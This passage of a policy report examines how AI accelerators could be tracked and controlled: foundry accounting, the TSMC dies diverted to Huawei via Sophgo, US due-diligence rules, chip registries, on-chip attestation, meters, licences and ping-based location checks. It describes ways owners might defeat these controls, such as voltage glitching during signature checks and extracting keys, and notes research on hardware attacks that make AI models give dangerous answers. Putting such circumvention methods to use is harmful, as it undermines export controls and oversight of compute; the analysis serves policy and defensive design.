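| 3% | 1% | 22,000 wafers | 27,200 wafers |

There are reasons to expect b to be larger. Accelerators come in few designs, and nearly all pass through advanced packaging, where someone can count them again. The remaining output is many designs for many customers, and the foundry may know what a die does only from what the customer tells it. For an inspector with access to factory records, the middle row is probably the most realistic, so a higher AI share helps.

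The last row may be closer for someone relying on outside estimates, because accelerator dies are large, which makes their yields lower and harder to guess. With 60 dies per wafer, one percentage point of yield is 360,000 dies on 600,000 wafers and 516,000 on 860,000 wafers. A foundry employee who recorded good dies as scrap could divert many accelerators without changing any wafer count, so an inspector would want to see the scrap destroyed. Scrap is also hard to define, because designers often sell dies with a few faulty cores as lower-grade products.

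### Chips that are hard to classify

The illustration assumes that every wafer is clearly AI or clearly not, although the 86% includes host processors and network chips. An inspector cannot always pick out accelerators by size. Apple's M3 Max, a laptop processor made on 3 nm, has 92 billion transistors, more than the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100. Accelerators can also be hard to recognize when they are made in parts. AMD is making the compute dies for its MI400 accelerator on 2 nm and other dies for the same package on 3 nm, so the 3 nm records alone would list only smaller parts that don't look like accelerators until a packaging plant joins them.

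Inspectors can solve most of these problems with a list of known designs, because only a few companies make large accelerators and they announce their products. The difficult case is an unfamiliar design from a customer the foundry does not know well. Even after the foundry identifies a die as an AI chip, it still has to find out who will receive it.

### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

Huawei has been under a strict US export ban since 2020, so TSMC could not legally make AI chips for it. TSMC made them anyway in 2023 and 2024 for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that ordered the dies as if for its own products and then diverted them to Huawei, according to an August 2026 letter from the House Select Committee on China. Sophgo has denied ever having a direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei (Clarke, *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find*).

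The diversion was discovered through a teardown rather than a count. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to study how they were made, found a TSMC die inside a Huawei Ascend 910B accelerator. The die matched a chip that Sophgo had ordered. TSMC then told the US and Taiwanese governments and stopped shipping to Sophgo, according to Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?*.

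Estimates of the number of dies range from two to three million. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* describes a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, in which government officials put the total at more than two million, all of them now with Huawei. Analysts cited in TrendForce's *TSMC Could Face $1B+ Penalty in U.S. Probe over Chips* (2025) put it at nearly three million. The House committee values the wafers at roughly $500 million, or about $170 to $250 per die. With 42 good dies on a wafer, that is about $7,000 to $10,500 per wafer. Epoch's estimate for a 5 nm wafer is much higher, at $17,500, but TSMC made these dies on its older 7 nm process, so a lower price is expected. The two die counts and the committee's valuation are therefore broadly consistent.

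Huawei's Ascend 910B uses four HBM stacks, so the seven million stacks that Samsung reportedly sent to China in December 2024 would be enough for about 1.75 million accelerators. By comparison, Epoch estimates that Amazon took about 1.1 million of its Trainium2 accelerators in all of 2025.

Material accounting at TSMC would not have caught this fraud. TSMC presumably knew how many wafers it had made for Sophgo, how many dies worked and when it shipped them. Sorting AI chips from other chips would not have helped much either, because Sophgo developed AI chips itself and could plausibly order AI dies. A high AI share at the leading edge would have been irrelevant, because the dies came from 7 nm lines. The fraud might have come to light if someone had applied the same accounting to Sophgo, which received millions of dies and should have been able to show products, sales or stock to match.

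The consequences for TSMC are undecided. In April 2025 Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. US rules allow fines of up to twice the value of the unauthorised transactions, which would be $1 billion on the $500 million estimate. In August 2026 the House committee still described the penalty as potential, and said that TSMC had cut ties with other firms over similar concerns.

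Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that, after the first discovery, TechInsights also found TSMC dies in several samples of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's next accelerator, along with an older generation of high-bandwidth memory.

### The US foundry due-diligence rule

BIS responded in January 2025 with a rule that changed what a foundry may assume about its customers. The warning signs it had given foundries in October 2023 included a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. But BIS found that chips with fewer transistors could exceed its performance limits, and that customers could lie about performance in ways a foundry would struggle to check. It decided to rely on the process and the number of transistors, which manufacturers can verify.

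Under the new rule, a foundry or packaging firm that exports a logic chip made at 16/14 nm or below must presume that it is a restricted data-centre AI chip. When the rule took effect, this meant that the firm needed a licence to send the chip anywhere in the world, unless one of these conditions held:

- BIS has approved the designer, or the designer qualifies for a temporary "authorised" status.
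- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, and attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging firm on BIS's approved list attests to the same thing.

For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The rule approximates a die's transistor count by multiplying its area by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre. On a process with 200 million transistors per square millimetre, a package reaches 30 billion with 150 square millimetres of silicon. The count covers every die in the package, so a customer can no longer stay under the limit by splitting an accelerator into smaller dies.

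BIS's original list had 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet, Amazon and Apple, and 24 approved packaging firms. Apple can order the M3 Max, a laptop processor with 92 billion transistors, because it is an approved designer, so the rule's transistor count matters mainly for customers that BIS has not approved.

Authorised status is for companies headquartered in Taiwan or in certain countries that cooperate with US export controls, provided they have no parent company in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. These companies must also give the foundry information, which it reports to BIS every quarter. The foundry completes a vetting form for each company, which includes warning signs such as a freight company listed as the final destination or a customer that seems to be paying too much.

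The rule would probably have stopped Sophgo. A Chinese company can be neither approved nor authorised, and TSMC shipped bare dies, so it could not have attested to the finished package. An approved packaging firm would have had to attest to it, or TSMC would have needed a licence. The rule would be less effective against a front company in Taiwan or Europe that hid its Chinese owners and filled in the form convincingly.

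### The rule in December 2026

For more than a year it was unclear whether the foundry due-diligence rule fully applied. It relied on a worldwide licence requirement introduced by the AI Diffusion Rule, so when BIS said it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, foundries could have concluded that the due-diligence requirements had lapsed too. The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) wrote in mid-2026 that the requirements remained in effect. The House committee said that, as far as it knew, TSMC and other foundries had kept following them, but it asked BIS to clarify the matter before anyone decided they had lapsed.

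The November 2026 rule keeps the presumption but, according to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), leaves fewer ways to overcome it for designers in places where advanced AI chips require a licence. It also replaces the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement with one based on destination. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept its worldwide jurisdiction over chips that foreign factories make with American technology, which allows it to regulate TSMC.

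이 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that attestations from foundries and approved packaging firms no longer count if the designer, or its ultimate parent, is in China, Russia or another country of concern, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. These designers can use only the approved or authorised route. The change is meant to stop Chinese investors from setting up Southeast Asian companies to order AI chips in pieces that fall below the limit. It matters most for foundries and packaging firms in South Korea. Six of the 24 approved packaging firms are Korean, and smaller chip designers had been the main users of the closed routes.

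BIS has shifted away from counting transistors. In January 2025 it was willing to accept a trustworthy count from almost any customer, but it now requires customers in the listed countries to prove who they are, even if the chip appears harmless. The Sophgo case had shown that a foundry learns little about the recipient from the chip itself.

Authorised status was due to become harder to get after 13 April 2026, but BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December. BIS expected the extension to add about 20 approved designers. After the new date, a designer must have applied for approval to have authorised status, and that status ends 180 days after the designer applies. The approved list and the quality of BIS's vetting will then matter more.

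### A registry that manufacturers supply

The quarterly reports under the 2025 rule are the closest existing thing to a chip registry filled in by manufacturers. For each authorised designer, the foundry gives BIS the product names, model numbers if known, and quantities sold. BIS chose to collect this from foundries because only a few companies can make such chips, far fewer than the designers and packaging firms they work with. The same reasoning would support a full registry, and it depends on the number of foundries, not on AI's share of their output.

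But the reports leave out most accelerators. They cover only authorised designers, not approved ones, so they would include a start-up's first 10,000 accelerators but not Nvidia's millions. They also give quantities sold, without scrap, stocks or serial numbers, so BIS could not use them to draw up a material balance.

A registry for counting accelerators at the factory would need the foundry to report good dies shipped, memory makers to report HBM, and packaging plants to report an identity for each finished accelerator. It could then check the totals against each other before a chip went on sale, so a designer could not leave chips out simply by failing to declare them.

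Giving each chip an identity is the easy part of counting accelerators. Nvidia already fuses secret keys into its GPUs. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes how Infineon, a German chipmaker, puts a cryptographic key into its chips at the factory so that buyers can confirm where they came from. In 2020 Infineon studied a more elaborate scheme, with location tracking and final programming in secure rooms at a subcontractor, and found that it would raise the price of a $2 microcontroller to $5. That was too much for a microcontroller, but an extra $3 would hardly matter for an accelerator that costs tens of thousands of dollars.

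The registry would also be far cheaper than the older way of guarding a production run. According to Semiconductor Engineering, companies used to send employees to watch the run, follow the chips to their destination and account for every sealed crate. That is impractical for millions of chips, especially when each contains dies from several suppliers.

Persuading companies to hand over the data would be harder. Customer volumes are among a foundry's most sensitive information. Taiwan and South Korea might also object to the US government running a registry that held their largest companies' order books.

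BIS would also need people to check the data. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describes BIS's budget as small and its technology as outdated, and thinks even the $450 million requested for 2027 would not be enough. Avellar favours checks that companies or independent auditors can carry out, although BIS has no system for accrediting auditors. A material balance for a handful of manufacturers would suit auditors well, because most of the work is comparing records.

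Avellar also separates checking where a chip is from checking who the buyer is. To check buyers, Avellar proposes searching corporate filings for hidden owners before export, the kind of check that might have raised questions about Sophgo. This search cannot show what the buyer does afterwards. Location checks that time a chip's replies to trusted servers work only once the chip is running, so Avellar expects them to provide little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. From the time an accelerator leaves the packaging plant until a data centre first switches it on, a registry would have to rely on what the shippers and buyers declared.

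## Is it easier to build verification into chips when a few companies design them?

Having few designers helps because fewer engineering teams have to add verification functions, and one company's firmware update can reach much of the installed base. AI's share of leading-edge wafers matters much less. However, most verification functions still exist only as designs, and sales of accelerators without them are growing.

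### Device keys and attestation

Attestation relies on a pair of mathematically linked keys. A chip signs messages with its private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge one. O'Gara and colleagues describe the process roughly as follows:

1. A security module in the chip generates both keys, and a registry records the public one.
2. The chip measures its own state, for example by computing a digital fingerprint of its firmware.
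3. The security module signs the measurement with the private key.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the registry, and the fingerprint against the approved firmware.

A valid report identifies the chip and its firmware, but not who was using the chip or for what. If someone feeds the security module false data, it will sign that data. The private key also has to stay inside the chip, because an owner who extracted it could use another device to impersonate the chip.

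The H100 can already do this for one GPU at a time, but large training runs use thousands. Ansari, citing a 2025 assessment, reports that the protected mode in which GPUs attest to their work did not yet cover jobs spread over several GPUs, but that Nvidia had indicated a later generation would. Similar features in ordinary processors have a discouraging record. Researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's SGX, which isolates sensitive programs from the rest of the computer.

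### Metering

A meter counts the work a chip has done. The H100 has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips, which engineers use to find bottlenecks, but the user can reset them. A meter used for verification has to resist tampering by an owner who wants a lower count. O'Gara and colleagues therefore suggest monotonic counters, which can only go up and keep their value when the power is off.

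A chip cannot easily keep a count of its operations when the power is cut. Flash memory keeps data without power, but it is too slow to record billions of operations one by one, and it wears out with constant writing. The chip could instead save the count once an hour, but an owner could then cut the power every 59 minutes so that the saved total never rose. To prevent this, a small capacitor could give the chip time to save a last value, or the counter could round up at every restart.

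A signed reading proves how much one chip has computed, but large models are trained on many chips. A US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision common in training, so such a run would take at least 3,000 chip-years, or about 12 days on 100,000 chips. The verifier therefore needs a way to add up the computation done by all the chips in a run.

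*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes signed receipts. Each chip attaches a receipt to every intermediate result it passes on, recording how much computation went into it, and the next chip adds its own work. The system can then report only that the total is, for example, below 10²⁶ operations, so the developer does not have to reveal the exact figure. The total would be too low if the developer did some of the work on chips without meters and brought in the results disguised as training data. The researchers think this problem is solvable but have not settled on a solution.

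### Limits on connections

Training a large model requires fast links between chips, so limiting those links caps the size of the cluster. O'Gara and colleagues describe two versions of this limit. In a fixed set, the manufacturer assembles pods of chips that communicate quickly with one another but slowly with anything outside. One proposal, from a BIS request for comment, would keep traffic in and out of the pod below 1 gigabyte a second, compared with 900 for the H100's NVLink connections. Under an adjustable cap, each chip checks the cryptographic identity of every chip it connects to and accepts only a set number of connections, which only a regulator or other trusted party can change.

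Either version would let an owner prove how large a cluster the chips can form. Both would probably need encryption on every fast link, so that only approved chips could read the traffic. The H100 has encryption hardware for its connection to the host processor but would need more for NVLink. Accelerators often fail in large clusters, so a fixed set of them would also need a secure way to accept replacements.

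The bigger weakness is that developers are learning to train models over slow links. Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections, and one run whose machines synchronised only once every 38 minutes. An owner could also tamper with a few chips and use them as bridges between pods, whereas evading a licence system would usually mean tampering with every chip.

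### Operating licences

An operating licence is a signed message that lets one chip do a stated amount of work. The chip stores the issuer's public key in memory that nobody can alter, and uses it to reject forgeries. The licence names the chip, so an owner cannot use it on another one. Each licence carries a higher number than the last, so the chip can reject one it has already used. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until the owner loads a new licence, which does not require an internet connection. With a built-in clock, licences could also expire, which would stop owners from stockpiling them.

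Intel already sells processors with features that customers unlock by buying a licence. In a design for AI chips from the research organisation RAND, an unlicensed GPU would run at 1% of its normal performance. Such a licence mainly controls use, but a chip running at full speed would be evidence that the issuer had approved it recently.

The most detailed circuit design is in James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025). The design spreads thousands of small licence-checking blocks across the chip, each controlling a piece of essential logic, so an attacker would have to defeat many of them. Each block would use about 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari suspects that 40,000 is too few, because defences against attackers who read secrets from a circuit's power use also take up space. The blocks could also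 complicate the chip's layout.

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues for a less drastic control, which would slow AI work by degrees and leave other programs on the machine running. It describes enforcement mechanisms in general as mostly policy proposals that engineers could not yet build.

Ansari's April 2026 ratings depend on how much the mechanism has to withstand. A rating of "Requires R&D" means the idea is technically plausible but lacks a working prototype.

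| Mechanism | Version closest to use | More demanding version |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Near-term, using security features already on sale | Requires R&D if it must resist a state that owns the chip |
| Metering | Requires R&D, even if it reuses existing counters | Requires R&D |
| Connection limits | Near-term, if imposed by equipment outside the chip | Speculative inside the chip |
| Operating licences | In use as legal reporting duties | Requires R&D if the chip enforces them |

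### FlexHEG since 2024

A designer who builds in any of these functions has to guess years ahead which rules governments will want. The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG) is an attempt to avoid guessing by adding one programmable checker. David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency came up with the concept, and Petrie, Aarne and colleagues turned it into a design in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (August 2024).

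In that design, a secure processor sits between the accelerator and the outside world and can inspect, encrypt or block everything going in or out. A sealed enclosure surrounds both chips. If its sensors detect a break-in, the device wipes its secrets and destroys the accelerator by blowing microscopic fuses. The rules are in the processor's firmware, and a new version needs signatures from a set number of authorised parties, which could be governments. The device might need an update every three months to keep working. To limit abuse, owners could always return to a permanent baseline, such as a cap on cluster size, and the device would never send out information without the owner's knowledge.

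IBM already sells small cryptographic processors in enclosures with the highest US rating for physical security. GPUs produce much more heat. By a rough calculation in the 2024 report, a 700-watt GPU behind two centimetres of copper would be about 42°C hotter than the outside of the enclosure, which is tolerable if the outside stays cool. The group was also building a demonstration unit from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000, though it did not expect the unit to meet the full security requirements.

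By April 2025 the group had concluded that key parts of Dalrymple's vision were probably infeasible, at least for early versions. Dalrymple had wanted chips to enforce the rules by themselves, so that no authority would need to know who owned them or where they were. But a chip cannot determine whether someone is looking for a software flaw to fix it or to exploit it. Relying on the chip alone would also require almost perfect protection against tampering, and nobody could justify that much trust in a new technology. Early devices would therefore need occasional inspections, and inspectors would need a list of owners and locations.

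The revised proposal makes automatic enforcement optional. Owners could use the same hardware just to prove claims about their work. The enclosure would then be easier to build, because it would have to show signs of tampering but would not have to destroy the chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) also considers ways to avoid waiting for a new accelerator, such as replacing the network card, which handles traffic between servers, with a version that does the checking. Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, which now looks far too early, since Ansari reported in April 2026 that nobody had yet built the design and tested it against physical attacks.

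### Which kind of dominance helps

The concentration of chip design in a few companies and AI's share of wafers can change independently. In 2025 AI used only about a tenth of 3–5 nm wafers, but four designers accounted for nearly 90% of CoWoS capacity. A law requiring meters in accelerators would have applied mainly to those four companies. If AI's share of TSMC's 3 nm output reaches 86% in 2027, that will not reduce the number of designers. The number is more likely to rise because Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have chip projects too, as O'Gara and colleagues point out.

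Having few designers and few product families should make verification easier to build into chips, because each extra design needs its own engineering and testing. Ten equal designers would mean roughly ten times the work of one. This argument depends only on designer concentration, so it would be just as strong if AI used 5% of wafers.

Concentration helps most with chips that are already in data centres. Accelerators with secure boot accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, so outsiders cannot add a licence check without the manufacturer's help. If Nvidia were willing, it could update a large part of the world's accelerators. Its new Fleet Intelligence requirement for neoclouds, described in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*, needs no new silicon. But concentration also gives Nvidia a veto, because AMD's cooperation could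 not make up for Nvidia's refusal.

The argument that high chip prices make verification easier to afford depends on demand for AI computing, which can be strong whatever AI's share of leading-edge chip output. Petrie and Aarne guess that buyers would tolerate a cost increase of 1–2% ordinarily, 5% to satisfy regulations and 20% with high-level support. On a $30,000 accelerator, those increases would be $300–600, $1,500 and $6,000.

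A chip designer would probably worry more about verification delaying its product than about the die area it takes up. Suppose a company sells a million accelerators a year at $30,000 each. If licence-checking blocks take up 0.5% of the die and the price falls in proportion, the company loses about $150 million a year. If the blocks delay the product by one month, they postpone $2.5 billion of sales. A designer that can sell every chip anyway also has little need to attract buyers with verification features.

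Designers do have some reasons to cooperate. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable monitoring could persuade governments to allow chip sales to more countries. It could also help Nvidia enforce its terms of service, which customers have broken by buying gaming GPUs in bulk for AI training.

One argument is that a rule would affect few non-AI chips. AI's share of wafers matters to that argument only if the rule starts from all chips made on advanced processes, as BIS's presumption for foundries does. A rule written for data-centre accelerators would exempt ordinary chips whatever AI's share. But people can get around a narrow rule by converting exempt chips. O'Gara and colleagues cite 2023 reports of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for data centres.

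### Lead times and the chips already sold

Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding new hardware to all the leading accelerator designs would take one to four years. They then use Epoch AI's data to estimate that older chips would stop being useful for frontier AI 2.7 to 3.9 years after the new ones went on sale. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years, so if designers started now, the new chips would displace the older ones between the second half of 2030 and late 2034.

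The second stage depends on how fast the installed base grows. If its total computing power doubles every year and nobody retires old chips, the chips in use at launch will make up 15% of the total after 2.7 years and 7% after 3.9 years. If computing power grows by 50% a year instead, they will still make up a third after 2.7 years.

Fast growth in computing power is a problem during the redesign, however, because the accelerators sold in those years also lack the new hardware. If computing power doubled every year, the unmodified stock would grow to between two and 16 times its original size by the time the new chips went on sale. AI's rising share of leading-edge wafers contributes to this growth. If the total number of wafers stayed fixed, an increase in AI's share from 60% to 86% would mean 43% more AI wafers a year. Those extra wafers would add to the unmodified stock until the redesign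 was finished, and after that they would shrink its share of the total faster.

Old chips also keep working after their share has shrunk. Companies training frontier models may no longer want them, but buyers of smuggled chips might.

Using firmware could shorten the wait, but security would be weaker. Petrie and Aarne describe an attack in which the owner installs altered firmware and disturbs the chip's voltage at the moment it checks the firmware's signature. On chips without protection against this, the altered firmware can pass the check.

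### Security holes

The obvious objection to all these mechanisms is that the owner physically has the chip and plenty of time to tamper with it. Ansari responds by grouping attackers by their resources. Companies trying to avoid paperwork would mostly look for software flaws, which secure boot and signed firmware can address. Better-funded groups could disturb a chip's voltage or extract keys by measuring its power use. States could cut into the silicon and edit circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips one at a time would be impractical. A state would do better to plant a flaw in the design or at the factory, which would affect every chip in a production run. Ansari argues that the protection does not have to be perfect, but that it should make cheating cost the first two groups more than complying and leave evidence if a state cheats.

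Tamper evidence is a reasonable standard where inspectors can visit. It offers less against smuggling, because the smugglers' customers will not admit inspectors and do not care about leaving evidence. Smuggled chips would have to stop working when someone tampers with them, which requires an enclosure that is harder to build.

Such an enclosure must also avoid false alarms. If 0.1% of enclosures wrongly detected tampering each year, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would have 100 false alarms a year, or about two a week. At $30,000 per accelerator, destroying one each time would cost $3 million a year.

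A security flaw can do more damage when a few companies design most chips. O'Gara and colleagues point out that with many different designs, a successful attack on one would affect only a fraction of all chips. If most accelerators share one company's security module, a single flaw could expose most of the chips in use. New chip generations come out about every two years, but they would limit the damage only for chips sold later.

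AI hardware is not very secure today. Lyngaas (2026), in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, reported findings that attackers can make major AI models misbehave by attacking the hardware that runs them. Physical protection is improving in some products. Amir (2026) reported in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* that AMD is building defences into the back of its silicon, apparently for its Versal line of reconfigurable chips, which are not its main data-centre accelerators.

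### Abuse by governments

The US government has tried to put a control function into commercial hardware before. In the 1990s the National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip, which encrypted voice calls but let authorised agencies listen in. Critics said the chip threatened privacy and had weaknesses that could have given others access, and few companies adopted it.

An AI chip that reports on its use raises the same worry about surveillance, and a chip that needs a licence lets the issuer, or anyone who steals the issuer's key, shut it down. Ansari rates remote shutdown as politically speculative because countries that import accelerators would resist giving a chip-producing state that power over them.

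O'Gara and colleagues recommend limiting the mechanisms to the most powerful data-centre hardware, checking rules on the chip so that less data leaves it, and publishing the design of the mechanisms but not of the rest of the chip. Petrie and colleagues would require several major states to approve any rule. Alternatively, they would use the hardware for verification without enforcement, which they argue would give states no new coercive power.

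The verification-only reply is convincing about coercion but weaker on privacy, because the group accepts that inspectors would need a register of owners and locations. The group responds that determined states can already carry out comprehensive surveillance.

Requiring several states to approve each rule would protect foreign buyers only if the chips rejected any update signed by the United States alone. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon are all American companies, so one government could pressure all of them. To be confident that the chips would reject such an update, a buyer in another country would need to examine the design and take apart a sample of the finished chips.

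## Can a chip's location be checked after it is sold?

A chip's location can be checked after sale if the chip is switched on and online, though only to within tens or hundreds of kilometres. That is precise enough to show that an accelerator sold to a company in Singapore is not in Shanghai. A smuggled accelerator will probably never respond to the check, but chips can also fail to respond for many innocent reasons. Location checks would therefore give investigators leads, and their value depends on how many of those leads investigators can follow up.

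### How delay limits distance

A signal travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, or 200 km in a millisecond (ms). If a server sends a message to a chip and the reply arrives t milliseconds later, the signal has covered at most 200 × t km. Half of that was the journey out and half the journey back, so

greatest possible distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in ms.

If a trusted server in Singapore gets a reply from an accelerator within 5 ms, the accelerator is no more than 500 km away. It cannot be in mainland China, which is about 2,200 km from Singapore at its nearest point, because a reply from there would take at least 22 ms. It could still be in Malaysia or on the Indonesian island of Sumatra.

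The real distance is nearly always shorter than the formula gives, because the formula counts extra time as distance. Cables follow coasts and roads, routers delay messages, and the chip needs time to prepare its answer. The result also doesn't depend much on the assumption of fibre. Even if the signal travelled by radio, at nearly 300,000 km a second, a 5 ms reply could not come from more than 750 km away.

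| Reply reaches Singapore within | Chip is at most this far away | What the reply rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | Kuala Lumpur and anywhere farther |
| 5 ms | 500 km | Jakarta, Bangkok and all of mainland China |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | All of mainland China |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | Shanghai and Beijing, but not Guangzhou |

An accidental or deliberate delay makes a chip look farther away than it is. No signal can travel faster than light, so a chip in Shenzhen cannot reply to a verifier in Singapore as quickly as a chip in Singapore can. A quick reply therefore shows that a chip is nearby, but a slow one does not show that it has moved. If a chip in Singapore took 30 ms to reply over a congested network, the verifier would learn only that it was somewhere within 3,000 km.

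Verifiers can narrow the result by using several trusted servers, known as landmarks, because the chip must lie within the limit that each one sets. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports CSET's estimate that the method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That distance corresponds to about a third of a millisecond of delay, so the time a chip takes to compute its answer also matters. An error of 32 km is unimportant for telling Singapore from China, but it could matter for a data centre close to the border of a restricted country.

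### Why the replies need signatures

Timing alone shows only that something nearby replied. A cheap computer in Singapore could answer for an accelerator that had left the country. The landmark therefore sends a random number, and the chip signs it with its attestation key. Because the number is new each time, nobody can reuse an old reply.

The signature shows which chip replied, and the delay limits how far away it can be. The landmark measures the delay, so the chip needs no trustworthy clock. Like attestation, the method fails if someone extracts the key from the chip.

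Satellite positioning signals often cannot get through data centre walls, and GPS is vulnerable to faked signals, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* A GPS check also relies on the chip to report where it is, whereas a ping lets the verifier make the measurement.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, made the case for delay-based checks. It concluded that a software-only version was feasible in the near future and would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Researchers have since demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. They used servers from Google's commercial cloud as landmarks, so a verifier might not have to build a new network.

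### CSET's comparison of methods

The most thorough assessment so far is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, which Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published in September 2026. It judges each method on four criteria. Roughly, verifiability is whether an outsider can confirm the answer, accuracy is how closely the method places the chip, security is how well it resists cheating, and repeatability is whether the verifier can keep repeating it.

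Feldgoise told Tavenner that the team reviewed physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory management tools, and geolocation. Geolocation includes GPS, pings, and "topology-based" methods, which estimate a chip's location from the networks it connects to. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. Every other method fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy.

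The team simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare physical inspections with pings, estimating what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. Pings have a cost advantage because an inspector has to travel to every site and return to repeat the check, while a landmark can query every chip in its region each day for almost nothing extra.

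Agreement across 10 million scenarios shows that the ranking holds when the inputs the researchers varied, such as costs, change, but it is limited evidence because every scenario shares the structure of their model. The ranking also compares cost per detection, and a ping detects a diverted chip only in the sense that it flags one that hasn't been confirmed to be in the right place. Someone then has to find the chip, or at least the people who sold it, which is why CSET recommends combining a ping system with physical inspections to follow up its leads.

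CSET describes the cost of location verification as "feasible but non-trivial". Landmarks are the main running expense of a ping system. CSET estimates that 39 to 500 are needed, according to R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2*. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 landmarks at roughly $25,000 a year each. At that price, 39 landmarks would cost just under $1 million a year and 500 would cost $12.5 million.

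Even the smallest of these networks would use up IAPS's original $1 million in about a year, though IAPS expected it to last several years. The earlier figure may assume fewer landmarks or existing cloud servers. The difference hardly affects the policy decision, because $12.5 million is less than 3% of the $450 million requested for BIS in 2027. These network estimates leave out the cost of investigating the leads, which could easily be larger.

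### Chips that don't answer

The CSET researchers think supporters of location verification have paid too little attention to its shortcomings. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the checks would help mainly by generating leads and by making smugglers spend money to get around them. The expense would deter some smuggling, but Feldgoise says it is impossible to know how much.

The hardest problem is how to interpret a chip's failure to respond. An accelerator might not respond because it has been smuggled to China, but it might also be in a warehouse, awaiting repair or in a data centre that its owner keeps off the internet for security. Suppose BIS tracked 3 million exported accelerators and 2% of them, or 60,000, were unresponsive at any time for innocent reasons. If another 50,000 were unresponsive because they had been smuggled, fewer than half of the unresponsive chips would be worth pursuing,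 and BIS could not tell which ones from the lack of a response alone.

Smuggling is easier to detect by checking all of a customer's chips together. An honest company with 1,000 accelerators would have about 20 not responding at any time, while a shell company that had shipped its whole order of 1,000 to China would have none responding. Erich Grunewald of IAPS told Transformer that smuggled shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000 that go straight into a data centre. Location checks should therefore be much better at exposing large shipments than small ones.

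A chip's failure to answer a location check is also informative only if the verifier knows that the chip exists and where it should be. With a factory registry, BIS would know which chips should answer, including any that the first buyer never enrolled. The factory cannot supply the intended locations, which change with each resale. IAPS recommends combining location checks with a central registry.

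CSET proposes making one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after repeated resale. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. CSET would also have a third party certified by BIS run the landmarks, to avoid conflicts of interest. A chip designer that ran them would be looking for evidence against its own customers.

Designers of a ping system must also choose which part of the chip produces the signature. According to R Street Institute, CSET found signing in software cheapest but least secure. Signing in new hardware would be the most secure but wouldn't help with chips already sold, so CSET chose firmware as the compromise. Firmware on older chips is still vulnerable to the attacks described in the previous section, and some controlled chips lack the secure enclave (an isolated area of the chip that holds its keys) that the method relies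 on.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a matching bill in the House. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original version would have required high-performance AI chips in export-control categories 3A090 and 4A090 to have "chip security mechanisms" before export, and exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Transformer reports that the original deadline was 180 days after enactment.

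The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a slower version in March 2026. The text Rehman quotes gives the Commerce Secretary up to a year to require a mechanism on any covered chip that is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow "reliable verification" of whether the chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern. If the Act became law this month, the deadline would fall in December 2027 instead of June. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity of all AI chips has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. At that rate, it would grow by 80% in the extra six months.

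This requirement does not appear to cover chips that are already in foreign data centres and stay there, since the text refers to chips that people export or transfer. Nvidia could still choose to cover them through a firmware update.

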